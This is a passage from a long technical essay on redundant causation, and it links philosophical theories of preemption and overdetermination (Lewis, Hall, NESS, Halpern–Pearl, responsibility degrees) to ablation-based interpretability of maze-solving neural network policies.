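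The findings transfer less well to agent C, because its redundancy differs from the kind in the name task. The name movers and their backups all attend to the same word, so they are several components that carry one cue, like the cheese channels in the maze-solving network. The OR gates follow the same pattern. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates almost always join heads with the same function, such as detecting repetition, whereas AND gates tend to join heads with different functions. If policies resemble GPT-2 small in this respect, backups for a single cue should be common, and an OR gate between a target and a proxy should be rarer.

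Testing for agent C therefore takes a step that the language-model studies did not need. The analyst would first use mazes where the cues conflict to find the internal channels through which the pill changes the action. She would then ablate those channels in mazes where the cues agree and rescore all the other channels, as in conditional co-ablation. The channels that carry the floor cue should gain importance. To confirm that the channels that gained importance carry the floor cue, she would keep the pill channels ablated and change the floor, which should now reverse the turn. Without this check, she could mistake further copies of the pill signal for the floor cue.

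The search has to start from the right pathway. For a policy like pill-first, the analyst could use conflict mazes to identify the pill channels, and the rest of the procedure would work. If the policy is saturating, neither cue dominates in conflict mazes, but swapping either cue's channels would still shift the probability, so she could start from either. The search is hardest when the pill pathway is spread over many channels and she finds only some of them. The remaining pill channels would then compensate for the ablated ones, and she might never find the floor pathway.

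None of these studies tested a policy that acts in an environment. Ahmad and colleagues found the same compensation in the base versions of their models, before any instruction tuning, so learning to predict text can produce it without further training. We don't yet know whether learning from reward also produces it, and there are reasons to think it might not. A language model trains on such varied text that many partly redundant routes can each be useful for some of it, whereas gradient starvation may discourage a second route in a policy trained in a narrow set of mazes.

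## Preemption and overdetermination in theories of causation

Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. In one version, the rocks strike together, and either would have shattered the bottle alone. In the other, Suzy's rock shatters the bottle before Billy's gets there. Philosophers use cases like these to test theories of what it is for one particular event to cause another. A network with a backup pathway raises the same difficulty.

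Under the simplest theory, the "but for" test that courts also use, one event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. This is a removal test on a single past event, and it fails in both versions. Without Suzy's throw, Billy's rock would still have shattered the bottle, and without Billy's throw, Suzy's rock would have shattered it. The test therefore counts neither throw as a cause, even though the bottle would not have shattered if neither had thrown.

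David Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, calls cases like these redundant causation. When Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw is the preempting cause and Billy's is a preempted backup. People agree on this, so a theory of causation has to give the same answer. When the rocks strike together, nothing distinguishes the two throws, and people are unsure whether each is a cause or only the pair is. Lewis therefore doesn't test theories on the symmetric case, though he rules out calling only one throw a cause.

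### Chains of dependence

*Causation* (Lewis, 1973) keeps the "but for" test as a definition of dependence between two events, but not of causation. On this theory, one event causes another if a chain of events leads from the first to the second and each event in the chain depends on the one before.

Suppose Billy has a rock ready but puts it down when he sees Suzy throw. The shattering doesn't depend on her throw, because Billy would have thrown if she hadn't. But it does depend on her rock being in mid-flight, because Billy has given up by then. Her rock is in mid-flight only because she threw it. This two-step chain of dependence makes her throw a cause, and no such chain starts from Billy. Lewis later called such cases early preemption, because something stops the backup well before the effect.

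Lewis holds that if Suzy's rock had not been in mid-flight, she would still have thrown it. On his view, the smallest departure from what actually happened is one where the rock vanishes in the air, even if that breaks a law of nature. He rejects the objection that Suzy would not have thrown her rock and Billy would then have thrown his, because this would mean reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause. Similarly, an ablation leaves everything upstream as it was.

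The chain theory fails when Suzy and Billy both throw and Suzy's rock arrives first. If her rock vanished in mid-flight, Billy's would hit the bottle a moment later, so the shattering doesn't depend on any earlier stage of her rock's flight. This is late preemption, in which nothing stops the backup process until the effect occurs. There is also no chain of dependence from either throw to the shattering when the rocks strike together.

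Lewis (1986), in the postscripts to *Causation*, tried to repair this with quasi-dependence. In an exact copy of the process that runs from Suzy's throw to the shattering, under the same laws but with Billy absent, the shattering depends on the throw. Whether a process is causal should not depend on events outside it, so the original process is causal too. Billy's throw doesn't qualify, because his rock never hits an intact bottle. When the rocks strike together, both processes run to the end, so both throws are causes. Quasi-dependence gives acceptable answers in both versions, but Lewis abandoned it in 2000 because of a different kind of example.

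### Influence and the two officers

A sergeant and a major shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers, who know that they must obey the higher rank if orders conflict, advance. Either order would have been enough, but Lewis judges that they advance because of the major's order. He credits Jonathan Schaffer with discovering such cases, known as trumping, and Bas van Fraassen with the example. Hearing the major may block the sergeant's order somewhere in each soldier's brain. If nothing blocks it, the sergeant's order is part of a complete process, just as it would be if the major were silent, and quasi-dependence wrongly implies that it is a cause.

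Lewis's new theory defines causation as a chain of influence. An event C influences an event E if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of C would have altered whether, when or how E happened. If Suzy's rock had been heavier, or she had aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have shattered differently, whereas the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. If the major had shouted "Take cover!", the soldiers would have taken cover, whatever the sergeant shouted. When the rocks strike together, altering either throw alters the shattering, so both are causes, as Schaffer points out in *Overdetermining Causes* (2003).

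Lewis still needs the chain for cases such as one he takes from Harry Frankfurt. A neuroscientist wants Jones to behave in a certain way and reads his brain to predict whether he will. She would take control if he were about to do anything else, but she never has to. No change to Jones's initial brain state would have changed his behaviour, so that state does not influence his behaviour directly. It does influence his brain state just after she decides not to intervene, and that later state influences his behaviour.

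An obvious objection is that almost everything influences everything else a little. Billy's rock exerts a minute gravitational pull on Suzy's, and a big dinner slows the poison that kills the diner. Lewis answers that influence comes in degrees and that we may ignore tiny amounts. If Billy's throw altered the shattering about as much as Suzy's, Lewis would accept it as a joint cause.

Schaffer also argues, in *Causation, Influence, and Effluence* (2001), that influence is neither necessary nor sufficient for causation. Pam presses a button and electrocutes Vic. She plainly caused the electrocution, even if no change in how she pressed the button would have changed it. A man idling at a switchboard could have changed the electrocution by playing with the switches, but he didn't cause it. Lewis's defenders can reply that playing with a switchboard is too distant from idling to count as an alteration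 of it. That reply depends heavily on what counts as "not-too-distant". Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, considers a counterexample by Ned Hall stronger than Schaffer's because it lacks even the stepwise influence that saves Lewis's theory in the case of Jones.

Some philosophers doubt that the simple test needed replacing. In *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation*, Coady (1999) argued that the debate about how to replace it was premature.

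### Sufficient sets in philosophy and law

An older approach defines causes in terms of sufficient conditions. J. L. Mackie proposed in 1965 that a cause is an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient for the effect. Suzy's throw does not guarantee the shattering by itself, but it does when combined with her good aim, the absence of obstacles and the bottle's position. Those other conditions would not guarantee the shattering without her throw. Mackie also required that no other sufficient set be present on the occasion. When the rocks strike together, Billy's set is also present, so neither throw is a cause by itself and only the two together count as one.

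The NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in 1985, drops Mackie's extra clause and defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that actually held. When the rocks strike together, each throw counts as a cause because it is necessary to a sufficient set that leaves out the other throw. Courts have a practical reason to prefer this answer. As the legal philosopher A. M. Honoré wrote in a passage that Schaffer quotes, the law must establish each agent's responsibility separately unless the agents were acting in concert. If a court found that only the two throws together broke the bottle, it would have nobody to hold liable.

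When Suzy's rock arrives first, the NESS test can still count Billy's throw as a cause. Take the set made up of his accurate throw, a clear path and a bottle that nobody moves. These conditions all hold, and they guarantee a broken bottle by the time his rock arrives, because either his rock breaks it or something else already has. His throw is necessary to the set, so it counts as a cause. The test would exclude his throw if the set had to include an intact bottle at the moment his rock arrives, since that condition did not hold, but this set does not include it. Lewis had warned that theories of this kind tend to confuse preempted backups with genuine causes, though he had no proof that they could not be repaired.

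Defenders of the NESS test reply that the set must be causally sufficient, meaning that every step of the ordinary process from throw to shattering must occur. Billy's rock never strikes the bottle, so the set containing his throw isn't causally sufficient. I find this reply convincing for the rocks, but it relies on already understanding which processes are causal, which is much of what the test was meant to explain.

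### Dependence and production

Hall argued in 2004 that no single theory will work because "cause" covers two relations. One is dependence, as in the "but for" test. The other is production, in which one event helps to bring about another through a connected process. Suzy's throw produces the shattering whether or not Billy's rock strikes too, although the shattering doesn't depend on her throw. Billy's throw produces it only if his rock strikes.

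An effect can also depend on an event without any process connecting the two. In one of Hall's examples, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would have shot down Suzy's bomber, and Suzy goes on to bomb her target. The bombing depends on Billy's shot, but no process leads from his shot to the target. Something similar happens in language models when a late layer lowers a word's score less than it normally does.

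Critics can object that this gives an ordinary word two meanings merely to save the theories. In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) goes further than Hall and gives up the search for a single causal relation. He thinks an account of causation should describe the many ways in which events are causally connected.

Trumping is harder for Hall to answer. He holds that production depends only on the process and the laws, the same assumption that underlies quasi-dependence. So if nothing blocks the sergeant's order, it produces the advance as much as the major's does. Hall could accept this and say that rank determines only what the soldiers would have done if the orders had conflicted. That seems reasonable to me, though it contradicts the judgement that made trumping a problem for Lewis.

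### Whether overdetermination occurs, and what it makes a cause

Martin Bunzl argued in 1979 that true overdetermination never occurs. Two rocks that hit a bottle together deliver more force than one, so they shatter it slightly differently than either would alone. That particular shattering needed both rocks, just as a fire needs both a match and oxygen, so the throws are joint causes and neither is redundant.

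This argument treats an event as fragile, meaning that any difference in its time or manner would make it a different event. Lewis describes a firing squad in which eight soldiers shoot and a ninth, gentle soldier does not. If death by eight bullets is a different event from death by seven, it is also a different event from death by nine, so the gentle soldier's failure to shoot caused the death as much as any bullet did. Lewis took this to refute extreme fragility. Schaffer also rejects it, and adds that we can imagine causes that don't combine like forces, such as two wizards whose spells turn a prince into a frog at the same moment.

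Lewis took one idea from Bunzl, that in many realistic cases an intermediate event depends on both causes even though the final effect requires only one. For example, two neurons might both stimulate a third, which fires vigorously when it receives both signals and feebly when it receives one. Either kind of firing is enough to set off a fourth neuron. The vigorous firing depends on both of the first two neurons and causes the fourth to fire, so a causal chain runs from each of them to the effect. Lewis called such intermediate events Bunzl events. He thought that cases without one would need perfectly sharp thresholds, which the laws of nature don't seem to provide, and he left those cases to be decided by whichever theory does best on the others.

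If overdetermination does occur, we must still decide whether each throw is a cause of the shattering or only the pair is. Schaffer argues that each is. Knowing that Suzy threw an accurate rock is enough to predict and explain the shattering, and a judge would blame her for the shattering, not merely for attempting it. A complete process also runs from her throw to the bottle. If only the pair is a cause, then either her throw contributed nothing, which makes the power of the pair mysterious, or it contributed a force that was enough to shatter the bottle.

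D. H. Mellor had argued the opposite. He held that a cause must raise the probability of its effect, and that Suzy's throw can't do so when Billy's already makes the shattering certain. Schaffer replies that preempting causes violate this rule too. If a weak thrower breaks the window and thereby stops a strong one from throwing, the weak throw caused the window to break even though it lowered the chance of that happening.

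Jaegwon Kim accepted that overdetermination was possible but thought it too much of a coincidence to be common. Schaffer replies that it is everywhere, because even a single large rock has two halves that are each heavy enough to break the window, and the forces inside the rock hold them together. A cue that a network stores in many channels has the same structure. Separate cues can also occur together without coincidence. In the T-maze, the type of world determines both the floor and the pill's location, so the two cues appear together in every episode.

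### Two policies with the same removal results

Two of the constructed maze policies differ in the same way. Suppose both cues point left, and let the effect be that g, the policy's leaning to the left, equals 1. The effect is g rather than the choice of arm because the policies choose an arm by chance, and Lewis developed his analyses for deterministic cases. Removing either cue alone leaves g at 1 in both the saturating policy and the pill-first policy. In the saturating policy, each cue is enough by itself and the clipping discards the surplus, so the cues overdetermine the effect, like rocks that strike together. In the pill-first policy, the pill sets g and the floor would have set it to the same value without the pill, so the floor is a preempted backup.

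Lewis's theory of influence distinguishes the pill-first policy from the saturating one by altering the cues instead of removing them, so the conflict test is a test of influence. Only the pill influences the pill-first policy, whereas both cues influence the saturating one. But Lewis counts only "not-too-distant" alterations, and the result for the saturating policy depends on how that vague phrase is read. Fading the pill to nothing leaves this policy's g at 1, and g falls only once the pill starts to point right. If a reversed pill is too distant an alteration, neither cue influences the saturating policy.

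*A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (Walkingshaw and Erwig, 2011) compares overdetermination and preemption using two diagrams of a private who charges if a general or a major orders him to. In the first, both orders stimulate the neuron that stands for charging. In the second, the general's order also inhibits a neuron that relays the major's. The private charges under the same combinations of orders in both. When both officers give the order, the paper's program for finding causes returns either order as a cause for the first diagram and only the general's for the second. The program applies Walkingshaw and Erwig's own theory of causation, so this doesn't settle which theory is right. It does show that on such a theory the causes depend on connections that removing orders can't reveal.

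### What could play the part of arriving first

Suzy's rock preempts Billy's by destroying the bottle before his arrives. The nearest equivalent in a network is a gate, a component that suppresses the floor's signal whenever the pill's signal is present. This is early preemption, because the gate blocks the floor's signal before the network computes its output.

The other candidate is a ceiling on the output, like the clipping in the saturating policy. A ceiling makes one signal redundant when the other is present, but it doesn't favour either, so by itself it gives overdetermination. If the signals have different weights, though, a ceiling can behave like a gate. For example, a new policy, the weighted policy, computes g as 2p + f, clipped to the range −1 to 1. It gives the same g as pill-first whether each cue points left, points right or is absent, because the pill outweighs the floor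 when present and the floor determines g when the pill is absent. The table compares the weighted policy with the saturating policy and with a version of pill-first that uses a gate. Each entry is the probability of going left, and both cues point left except as described.

| Test | Saturating | Pill-first with a gate | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill removed from the maze | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
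| Floor cue reversed | 0.5 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| Pill faded to half strength | 0.993 | 0.924 | 0.993 |
| Pill signal disabled after the gate | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.993 |

The experiment in the last row is based on Lewis's chain of dependence. In the gated policy, the pill's signal closes the gate before it reaches the output. If the analyst disables the signal before the gate, the floor's signal gets through and the output doesn't change. If she disables it after the gate, the gate has already blocked the floor's signal and the output is no better than a guess. The Halpern–Pearl definitions of actual causation similarly hold some variables fixed while changing others. The other two policies have no gate, so she disables the pill's signal just before the network adds the two signals together, and the floor's signal compensates.

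A pathway that seems unnecessary in early layers but necessary in later ones is thus evidence of a gate, though not proof. Huang and Chang found a similar pattern in their summary token, probably because earlier layers were still writing the answer into it. The analyst should also check that the floor's signal is weaker when the pill is present than when it is absent. A later component may also compensate for the disabled signal, as some do in language models, which would make the gate hard to detect.

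The weighted policy is a case of trumping, and theories of causation disagree about which cues are causes. Altering the floor has no effect while the pill points left, so on Lewis's theory of influence only the pill is a cause. But the floor's signal reaches the output intact and would have been enough to produce it, so on Hall's account of production both cues are causes. Lewis could not find out whether a soldier's brain blocks the sergeant's order, but an analyst can check whether a network blocks the floor's signal. I think she should report both that the pill prevails when the cues conflict and that the floor's pathway is still active.

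A gate can also close partially. In the simplified backup that Gong and colleagues analysed, the output was q + (1 − q) · b, where q was the main pathway and b the backup. This equals q + b − qb, which stays the same when q and b are swapped. A network in which the pill gates the floor in this way would therefore behave identically to one in which the floor gates the pill, for all cue strengths between 0 and 1. Only testing the network's internals could show which pathway preempts the other.

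The order of the layers doesn't by itself show whether one cue preempts the other. Many networks add each layer's output to a running total. If the pill's signal is added at the third layer and the floor's at the ninth, the pill's signal has in a sense arrived first. But the total is the same in either order, so a ceiling applied at the end treats the two signals alike. The order matters only if a later component acts as a gate, reading the total and suppressing the floor's signal.

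Networks do have the perfectly sharp thresholds that Lewis thought the laws of nature lack. Clipping, for example, returns exactly 1 for any sum above 1. The saturating policy still has a candidate for a Bunzl event, because the sum before clipping is 2 and depends on both cues. But getting a chain from each cue to g requires assuming, as Lewis did about his vigorous neuron, that without the sum of 2 there would have been no signal at all, rather than a sum of 1. Max pooling, a common operation in image networks, removes even this candidate because it passes on only the largest of a group of activations. If the pill and floor detectors are both at 1, the result is 1, and later activations that depend only on that result are the same as if one detector had been at 1 and the other at 0. Bunzl's argument that the two causes must combine to make a different effect doesn't apply there.

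Late preemption proper can occur in a policy that acts over several steps. Suppose the pill's pathway responds at once, while the floor's pathway needs two more steps because it averages what the agent has seen. The agent turns left because of the pill and is already in the left arm when the floor's pathway would have turned it. Removing the pill would delay the agent's entry by two steps without changing which arm it enters, so an analyst who records only the arm would miss the effect. This dependence fits L. A. Paul's 1998 suggestion that a cause may be an event without which the effect would have come later.

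A delay can also mean that the policy adds up evidence from both cues until it has enough to turn. Removing the floor cue instead can distinguish this from preemption. The agent should turn at the usual step if the pill preempts the floor, and late again if the policy adds up evidence.

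## Computing the actual cause of a single action

Lewis and his critics tested their theories against people's judgements about who caused what in stories. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned part of this debate into a calculation. Someone writes the story as a set of equations, and a definition determines which events in it were actual causes. An actual cause of a left turn is what caused that particular turn, not what tends to cause left turns. The method seems well suited to policies, since a network already consists of equations. But a network has too many variables to include all of them, and the answer can depend on which ones the analyst chooses.

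### One episode as a set of equations

A structural causal model contains exogenous variables, which represent background facts the modeller takes as given, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that computes its value from other variables. The modeller also lists the values each variable can take. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. If no variable influences itself through the others, the context determines the value of every variable in the model. To intervene on a variable, the modeller replaces its equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged.

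In the T-maze, the exogenous variable is the type of world, which determines where the pill is and what the floor is made of. Suppose that in one episode the pill is in the left arm and the floor is sand. Let P be 1 if the pill points left, F be 1 if the floor points left, and L be 1 if the agent goes left. For now, a cue that doesn't point left is absent and has the value 0. To keep the model deterministic, suppose also that an agent with no cue stops at the junction instead of guessing, so L is 0.

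With these values, the saturating policy has the equation

L = P or F,

so the agent goes left if at least one cue is present. In this episode, P, F and L are all 1.

### The 2005 and 2015 definitions

Write X = x for the candidate cause, which may combine the values of several variables, and φ for the effect. Both versions of the definition have three conditions:

- AC1: X = x and φ both happened.
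- AC2: φ depends on X, in a sense that differs between the versions.
- AC3: no smaller part of X = x satisfies AC1 and AC2.

Without AC3, the pill's position together with the colour of the walls would count as a cause whenever the pill's position did.

For the 2005 version of AC2, Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, divide the endogenous variables into two sets. Z contains X and, roughly, the process that leads from X to the effect, and W contains everything else. The candidate passes if there is an alternative value x′ for X and a setting w′ for W such that

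(a) φ fails when X = x′ and W = w′, and

(b) φ holds when X = x, whichever variables in W the analyst sets to their values in w′ and whichever variables in Z she returns to their actual values.

Clause (a) is the "but for" test under altered circumstances. Clause (b) requires that the alterations not interfere with the process by which X produced the effect.

The phrase "only some of the variables in W" corrects a fault in the original 2001 version, which Hopkins and Pearl showed with an example. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots his own gun. A loads, B doesn't shoot, and C does. The 2001 version counted A's loading as a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if B had shot and C had not. The 2005 version doesn't count it, because clause (b) fails when the analyst cancels C's shot but leaves B as he was. The prisoner then survives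 even though A loaded the gun.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) replaced both clauses with a simpler one. The candidate passes if there is an alternative value x′ and a set of variables W such that φ fails when X = x′ and the variables in W keep their actual values. The analyst may hold variables outside X at their actual values but may not set them to other values. Halpern proved that any single event that passes the plain "but for" test is a cause under all three versions. He also proved that every part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the two older ones, so the newest version is the strictest.

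### Two policies that turn left

Under the 2005 version, each cue is a cause in the saturating policy. To test the pill, we put F in W and set F to 0. Without the pill, L is 0, so clause (a) holds. With the pill, L is 1 whether F is 0 or 1, so clause (b) holds. The same argument shows that the floor is a cause.

Under the 2015 version the analyst can't set F to 0 while testing the pill, because F was 1. If she removes only the pill, the floor still sends the agent left, so the pill is not a cause, and neither is the floor, for the same reason. Removing both gives L = 0, and no smaller change does, so the cause is the combination of P = 1 and F = 1, and each cue is only part of it. Halpern sees it as an advantage that this version distinguishes a policy that needs either cue from one that needs both, where each cue would be a cause by itself. The 2005 version gives the same answer for both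 policies.

The pill-first policy needs a variable for its backup:

B = F and not P

L = P or B.

In this episode B is 0 because the pill is present. Under the 2015 version, if the analyst freezes B at 0 and removes the pill, L becomes 0, so the pill is a cause. Removing the floor cue while the pill is present never changes L, whatever she freezes. Removing both cues changes L, but the pill passes the test alone, so AC3 excludes the pair. The floor cue is therefore not part of any cause.

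The 2005 version reaches the same result differently. The analyst has to set P to 0 to make the action depend on the floor. Under clause (b), she can then return B to its actual value of 0. L is 0 in that case even though the floor points left, so the floor does not count as a cause. Halpern and Pearl treat Suzy and Billy in the same way, with a variable for whether Billy's rock hits an intact bottle.

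If we substitute the equation for B into the equation for L, we get

L = P or (F and not P),

which has the same value as "P or F" for every combination of cues. Someone who knows only the cues and the actions must therefore write the same model for both policies and reach the same answer for both. Halpern and Pearl draw a general moral from the rocks. To argue that one event rather than another was the cause, we need a variable whose value depends on which of them was.

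The variable also has to correspond to something in the network. We could equally define C = P and not F, write L = F or C, and conclude that only the floor caused the left turn. Halpern accepts this flexibility. In a forest fire example, he adds a variable with the same equation as B and argues that including it shows which aspects of the fire the modeller cares about. That is not enough for a policy, where the question is what the network does. The analyst needs to find a component that is inactive when both cues are present, active when only the floor cue is present, and necessary for the left turn when the pill is missing. She can then freeze that component and remove the pill. This is in effect the earlier test in which she disabled the pill's signal after the gate.

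For the saturating policy, the answer can change when the causal model includes other variables. Suppose one neuron detects the pill without the floor, another detects the floor without the pill, and a third detects both together, and any of them sends the agent left. Halpern shows that a model of this form makes each cue a full cause even under the 2015 version. Removing the pill switches off the neuron for both cues, and freezing the floor-only neuron at 0 stops it from sending the agent left instead. If a network with the same behavior uses a single neuron to hold the sum P + F, freezing that neuron at 2 keeps the agent going left, so each cue is still only part of a cause.

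### When a cue could have pointed right

In the grass-sand maze, each cue can point right but is never absent. So suppose each cue can point left, point right or be absent, and an agent whose cues cancel out also stops at the junction. The table gives the causes of the left turn when both cues point left, for different lists of possible values. It includes the weighted policy (2p + f, clipped), which has no gate and so needs no B.

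| Policy | Version | Left or absent | Left or right | Left, right or absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturating | 2005 | each cue | each cue | each cue |
| Saturating | 2015 | only the pair | each cue | each cue |
| Weighted | 2005 | each cue | pill | each cue |
| Weighted | 2015 | only the pair | pill | pill |
| Pill-first with B | 2005 | pill | pill | pill |
| Pill-first with B | 2015 | pill | pill | pill |

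Once cues can point right, reversing either one stops the saturating policy from going left, so each cue passes the plain "but for" test. If left and right are the only values a cue can take, the agent goes left only when both cues point left, so a policy that looked like "P or F" is now described by "P and F".

In the weighted policy, reversing the pill sends the agent right, while reversing the floor has no effect, so the pill is the only cause under the 2015 version. Under the 2005 version, the floor is also a cause if the pill could have been absent, because the floor would then have determined the turn. Only the gated policy gives the same result under every version.

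Halpern discusses a case like the weighted policy. One company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, when 80 is enough to kill the fish. Under the 2015 version, only the larger polluter is a cause. Under the older versions, the smaller one is also a cause if the larger could have dumped between 21 and 79 kilograms, but not if its only options were 0 and 100. Halpern says it isn't clear what the right answer is.

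For a policy, the dependence on possible values is easier to accept if the analyst states the alternative. Halpern and Pearl allow for claims like "Susan's running rather than walking caused her fall". In the saturating policy, it made a difference to the turn that the pill pointed left rather than right, but not that it pointed left rather than being absent. A conflict test supports the first claim and a removal test supports the second, and the two results don't contradict each other.

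### Degrees of responsibility

Every supporter of a candidate who wins 11–0 is a cause of the victory under the older definitions, as is every supporter of one who wins 6–5. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted to capture the sense that each vote matters less in the 11–0 case. They define the degree of responsibility of a cause as

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the effect depends on the cause. Something that is not a cause has degree 0. In the 6–5 election k is 0 and each winning vote has degree 1. In the 11–0 election five other voters must switch sides first, so each vote has degree 1/6.

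In the saturating policy, with cues either present or absent, the action depends on the pill only after the analyst removes the floor cue. So k is 1, and the pill and the floor each have degree 1/2. If three cues were each sufficient, each would have degree 1/3. Degrees of responsibility are not shares of the credit, so they don't have to add up to 1. In the 6–5 election, each of the six winning votes has degree 1, for a total of 6.

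The earlier policy goes left if cues A and B both point left, or if C and D both do. Testing one cue at a time found nothing, but the measure also detects the redundancy in this policy. Removing C makes the action depend on A, so A has degree 1/2, and so do B, C and D. Under the 2015 version, the action has four causes: the pairs A and C, A and D, B and C, and B and D.

Chockler and Halpern used the 2001 definition, which agrees with the 2005 one about the causes in both policies. In the gated pill-first policy, the floor has degree 0. The action depends on the pill when F and B keep their actual values, 1 and 0. No other variable has to change, so the pill has degree 1.

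That calculation uses a setting in which the floor cue is in view, the pill is absent and the backup is silent. The network never reaches this state unless somebody intervenes. If such settings are ruled out, as Chockler and Halpern consider doing, the analyst must remove the floor cue to make the pill matter, and the pill's degree of responsibility falls to 1/2. They give both values, 1 and 1/2, for Suzy's throw. If the pill is allowed to point right, its degree is 1 whether or not such settings are ruled out, because reversing it changes the action without them. In the saturating policy, allowing the cues to point right raises the degree of both from 1/2 to 1.

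An analyst who doesn't know whether a gate exists can average over the possibilities. If she thinks there is a 60% chance of a gated pill-first policy, where the pill's degree is 1, and a 40% chance of a saturating one, where it is 1/2, the pill's expected degree is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and the floor's is 0.2. Chockler and Halpern call such an average a degree of blame when the probabilities are what an agent believed before it acted.

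### Whether preemption needs proof

In the weighted policy, the floor's signal reaches the output, but under the 2015 version the floor is not even part of a cause once the pill can point right. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, objects to results of this kind. In his example, Jane gives Bob half a dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole dose, and it takes a whole dose to kill him. If Julie could have given nothing, that change alone would have saved Bob, so she is the only cause under the 2015 version. If her only alternative was half a dose, Bob would have survived only if both women had given less, so Jane is also part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why whether Jane's action is part of the cause should depend on what Julie could have done.

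Dyrkolbotn proposes a principle of presumption. If an event would have been necessary for the effect had some of the actual causes been different, we should count it as a cause too, unless some variable that is not itself a cause shows that something blocked it. Billy's throw is not a cause because his rock never hits the bottle. In the gated policy, B plays the same part as the variable for Billy's rock hitting the bottle. Its value of 0 is evidence that the floor's signal was blocked, and B would have been 1 in any setting where the floor would have mattered. The weighted policy has no such variable, so the floor is an overdetermining cause under this principle.

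This seems the better description of a network, because it ties a claim of preemption to a component the analyst can look for. It is also demanding, because an analyst who has not yet found the gate would have to call the floor a cause and might be wrong.

Dyrkolbotn's second criticism concerns AC3. If Mary and Mia each give 99% of a dose in Julie's place, Jane's half dose becomes part of a cause again, because removing Jane's and Mary's doses leaves Bob just short of a lethal amount. Dyrkolbotn sees no good reason for the difference. Similarly, in a network, a weak floor signal could be irrelevant beside one strong pill channel but part of a cause beside two pill channels that each fall slightly short alone, even though the number of channels carrying the pill's signal should not determine whether the floor matters.

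The 2005 version also violates the principle in a more elaborate case. Jane gives Bob a lethal poison, and two other people each give him an antidote, but two doses of this antidote act like poison. Removing both antidotes makes his death depend on Jane, but removing only one leaves an antidote that saves him, so clause (b) fails and she is not a cause. Dyrkolbotn argues that the possibility of preventing a death shouldn't excuse the poisoner.

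### What counts as normal

Suppose an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee, and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The victim survives if there is an antidote or no poison, which has the same form as "P or F". Under the 2005 version, the antidote is therefore a cause of survival, although most people would say it did nothing. Partly because of cases like this, Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concluded that causation depends on more than the equations. Halpern and Hitchcock later proposed that the analyst may use a counterfactual situation only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened.

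Normality is hard to define for a policy. If normal means common in training, where the two cues always agree, then any situation where one cue is absent or the cues conflict is abnormal. The only change left is to reverse both cues together, which makes the pair the cause for every policy in the table, so the definitions could no longer tell the policies apart. If normal means what the designers intended, the answer partly reflects their intentions, which may be what the analyst is trying to check.

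Excluding abnormal settings can also rule out correct causes along with wrong ones. Halpern discusses a train that reaches its station whichever of two tracks a switch selects. If each track has its own variable, the analyst can flip the switch while holding the unused track fixed as unused. The train then never arrives, so the switch counts as a cause of its arrival. Halpern excludes this setting as abnormal. A component that routes the pill's signal through one of two equivalent channels would raise the same problem, and most analysts would not call the routing a cause of the left turn. But the setting that made the pill a cause in the gated policy, with no pill and a silent backup, is abnormal for the same reason. Excluding it would leave only the pair as a cause under the 2015 version if each cue can only be present or absent.

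Rosenberg and Glymour (2018), in *Review of Joseph Halpern, Actual Causality*, also criticize the book in which Halpern developed the theory. They argue that the normality conditions undermine its treatment of various cases, and that without them the theory gives implausible results.

### Computation and chance

Testing every combination is easy with two cues and a backup, but not in a whole network. To decide whether one attention head in GPT-2 small is a cause under the 2015 version, a direct search would try freezing every subset of the other 143 heads, about 10⁴³ subsets. Halpern proved that deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. The older versions are harder still, because the analyst must find suitable altered circumstances and then check clause (b) for many combinations. The definitions are practical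 only after someone has reduced the network to a few variables, and the analyst can't use them to find a backup that this reduction left out.

The equations are also deterministic, but the maze policies choose an arm probabilistically. Halpern and Pearl put the probabilities on the contexts, and *Structure-Based Causes and Explanations in the Independent Choice Logic* (Finzi and Lukasiewicz, 2012) extends Halpern and Pearl's notion of actual cause to probabilistic causal models. We can treat the random number that selects the action as an exogenous variable N, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent goes left if N is below its probability of going left.

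Take the saturating policy in an episode where both cues point left, the agent goes left, and each cue could have pointed right. Its probability of going left is 0.993 with both cues pointing left, 0.5 with one reversed and 0.007 with both reversed. The 2015 version then gives a different answer for each range of N:

- If N is between 0.5 and 0.993, reversing either cue would have changed the turn, so each cue is a cause.
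- If N is between 0.007 and 0.5, only reversing both would have changed it, so only the pair is a cause.
- If N is below 0.007, the agent would have gone left anyway, and no cue is a cause.

Just under half of the left turns fall into each of the upper two ranges. The same action, taken after the same observation, can therefore have different causes in two episodes, depending on a random number that few analysts record. The calculation also assumes that the agent would have drawn the same number if the cues had been different.

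The analyst could instead treat the probability as the effect, but the definitions need an effect that either happens or doesn't, so the analyst has to choose a threshold. The unclipped policy goes left with probability 0.99995 when both cues point left and 0.993 when one is absent. If the effect is "a probability above 0.999", removing either cue prevents it, and each cue is a cause under both versions. If the effect is "a probability above 0.9", either cue is enough, and under the 2015 version only the pair is a cause.

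## Dividing credit between redundant cues with Shapley values

The Shapley value divides the credit for an action among cues, whereas definitions of actual cause only identify the action's causes and degrees of responsibility only grade them. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation, and analysts now use it widely to explain the outputs of machine-learning models. When two cues are redundant, it gives each a share, whereas removing them one at a time gives neither any credit. The size and meaning of the shares depend on choices the analyst makes before calculating them.

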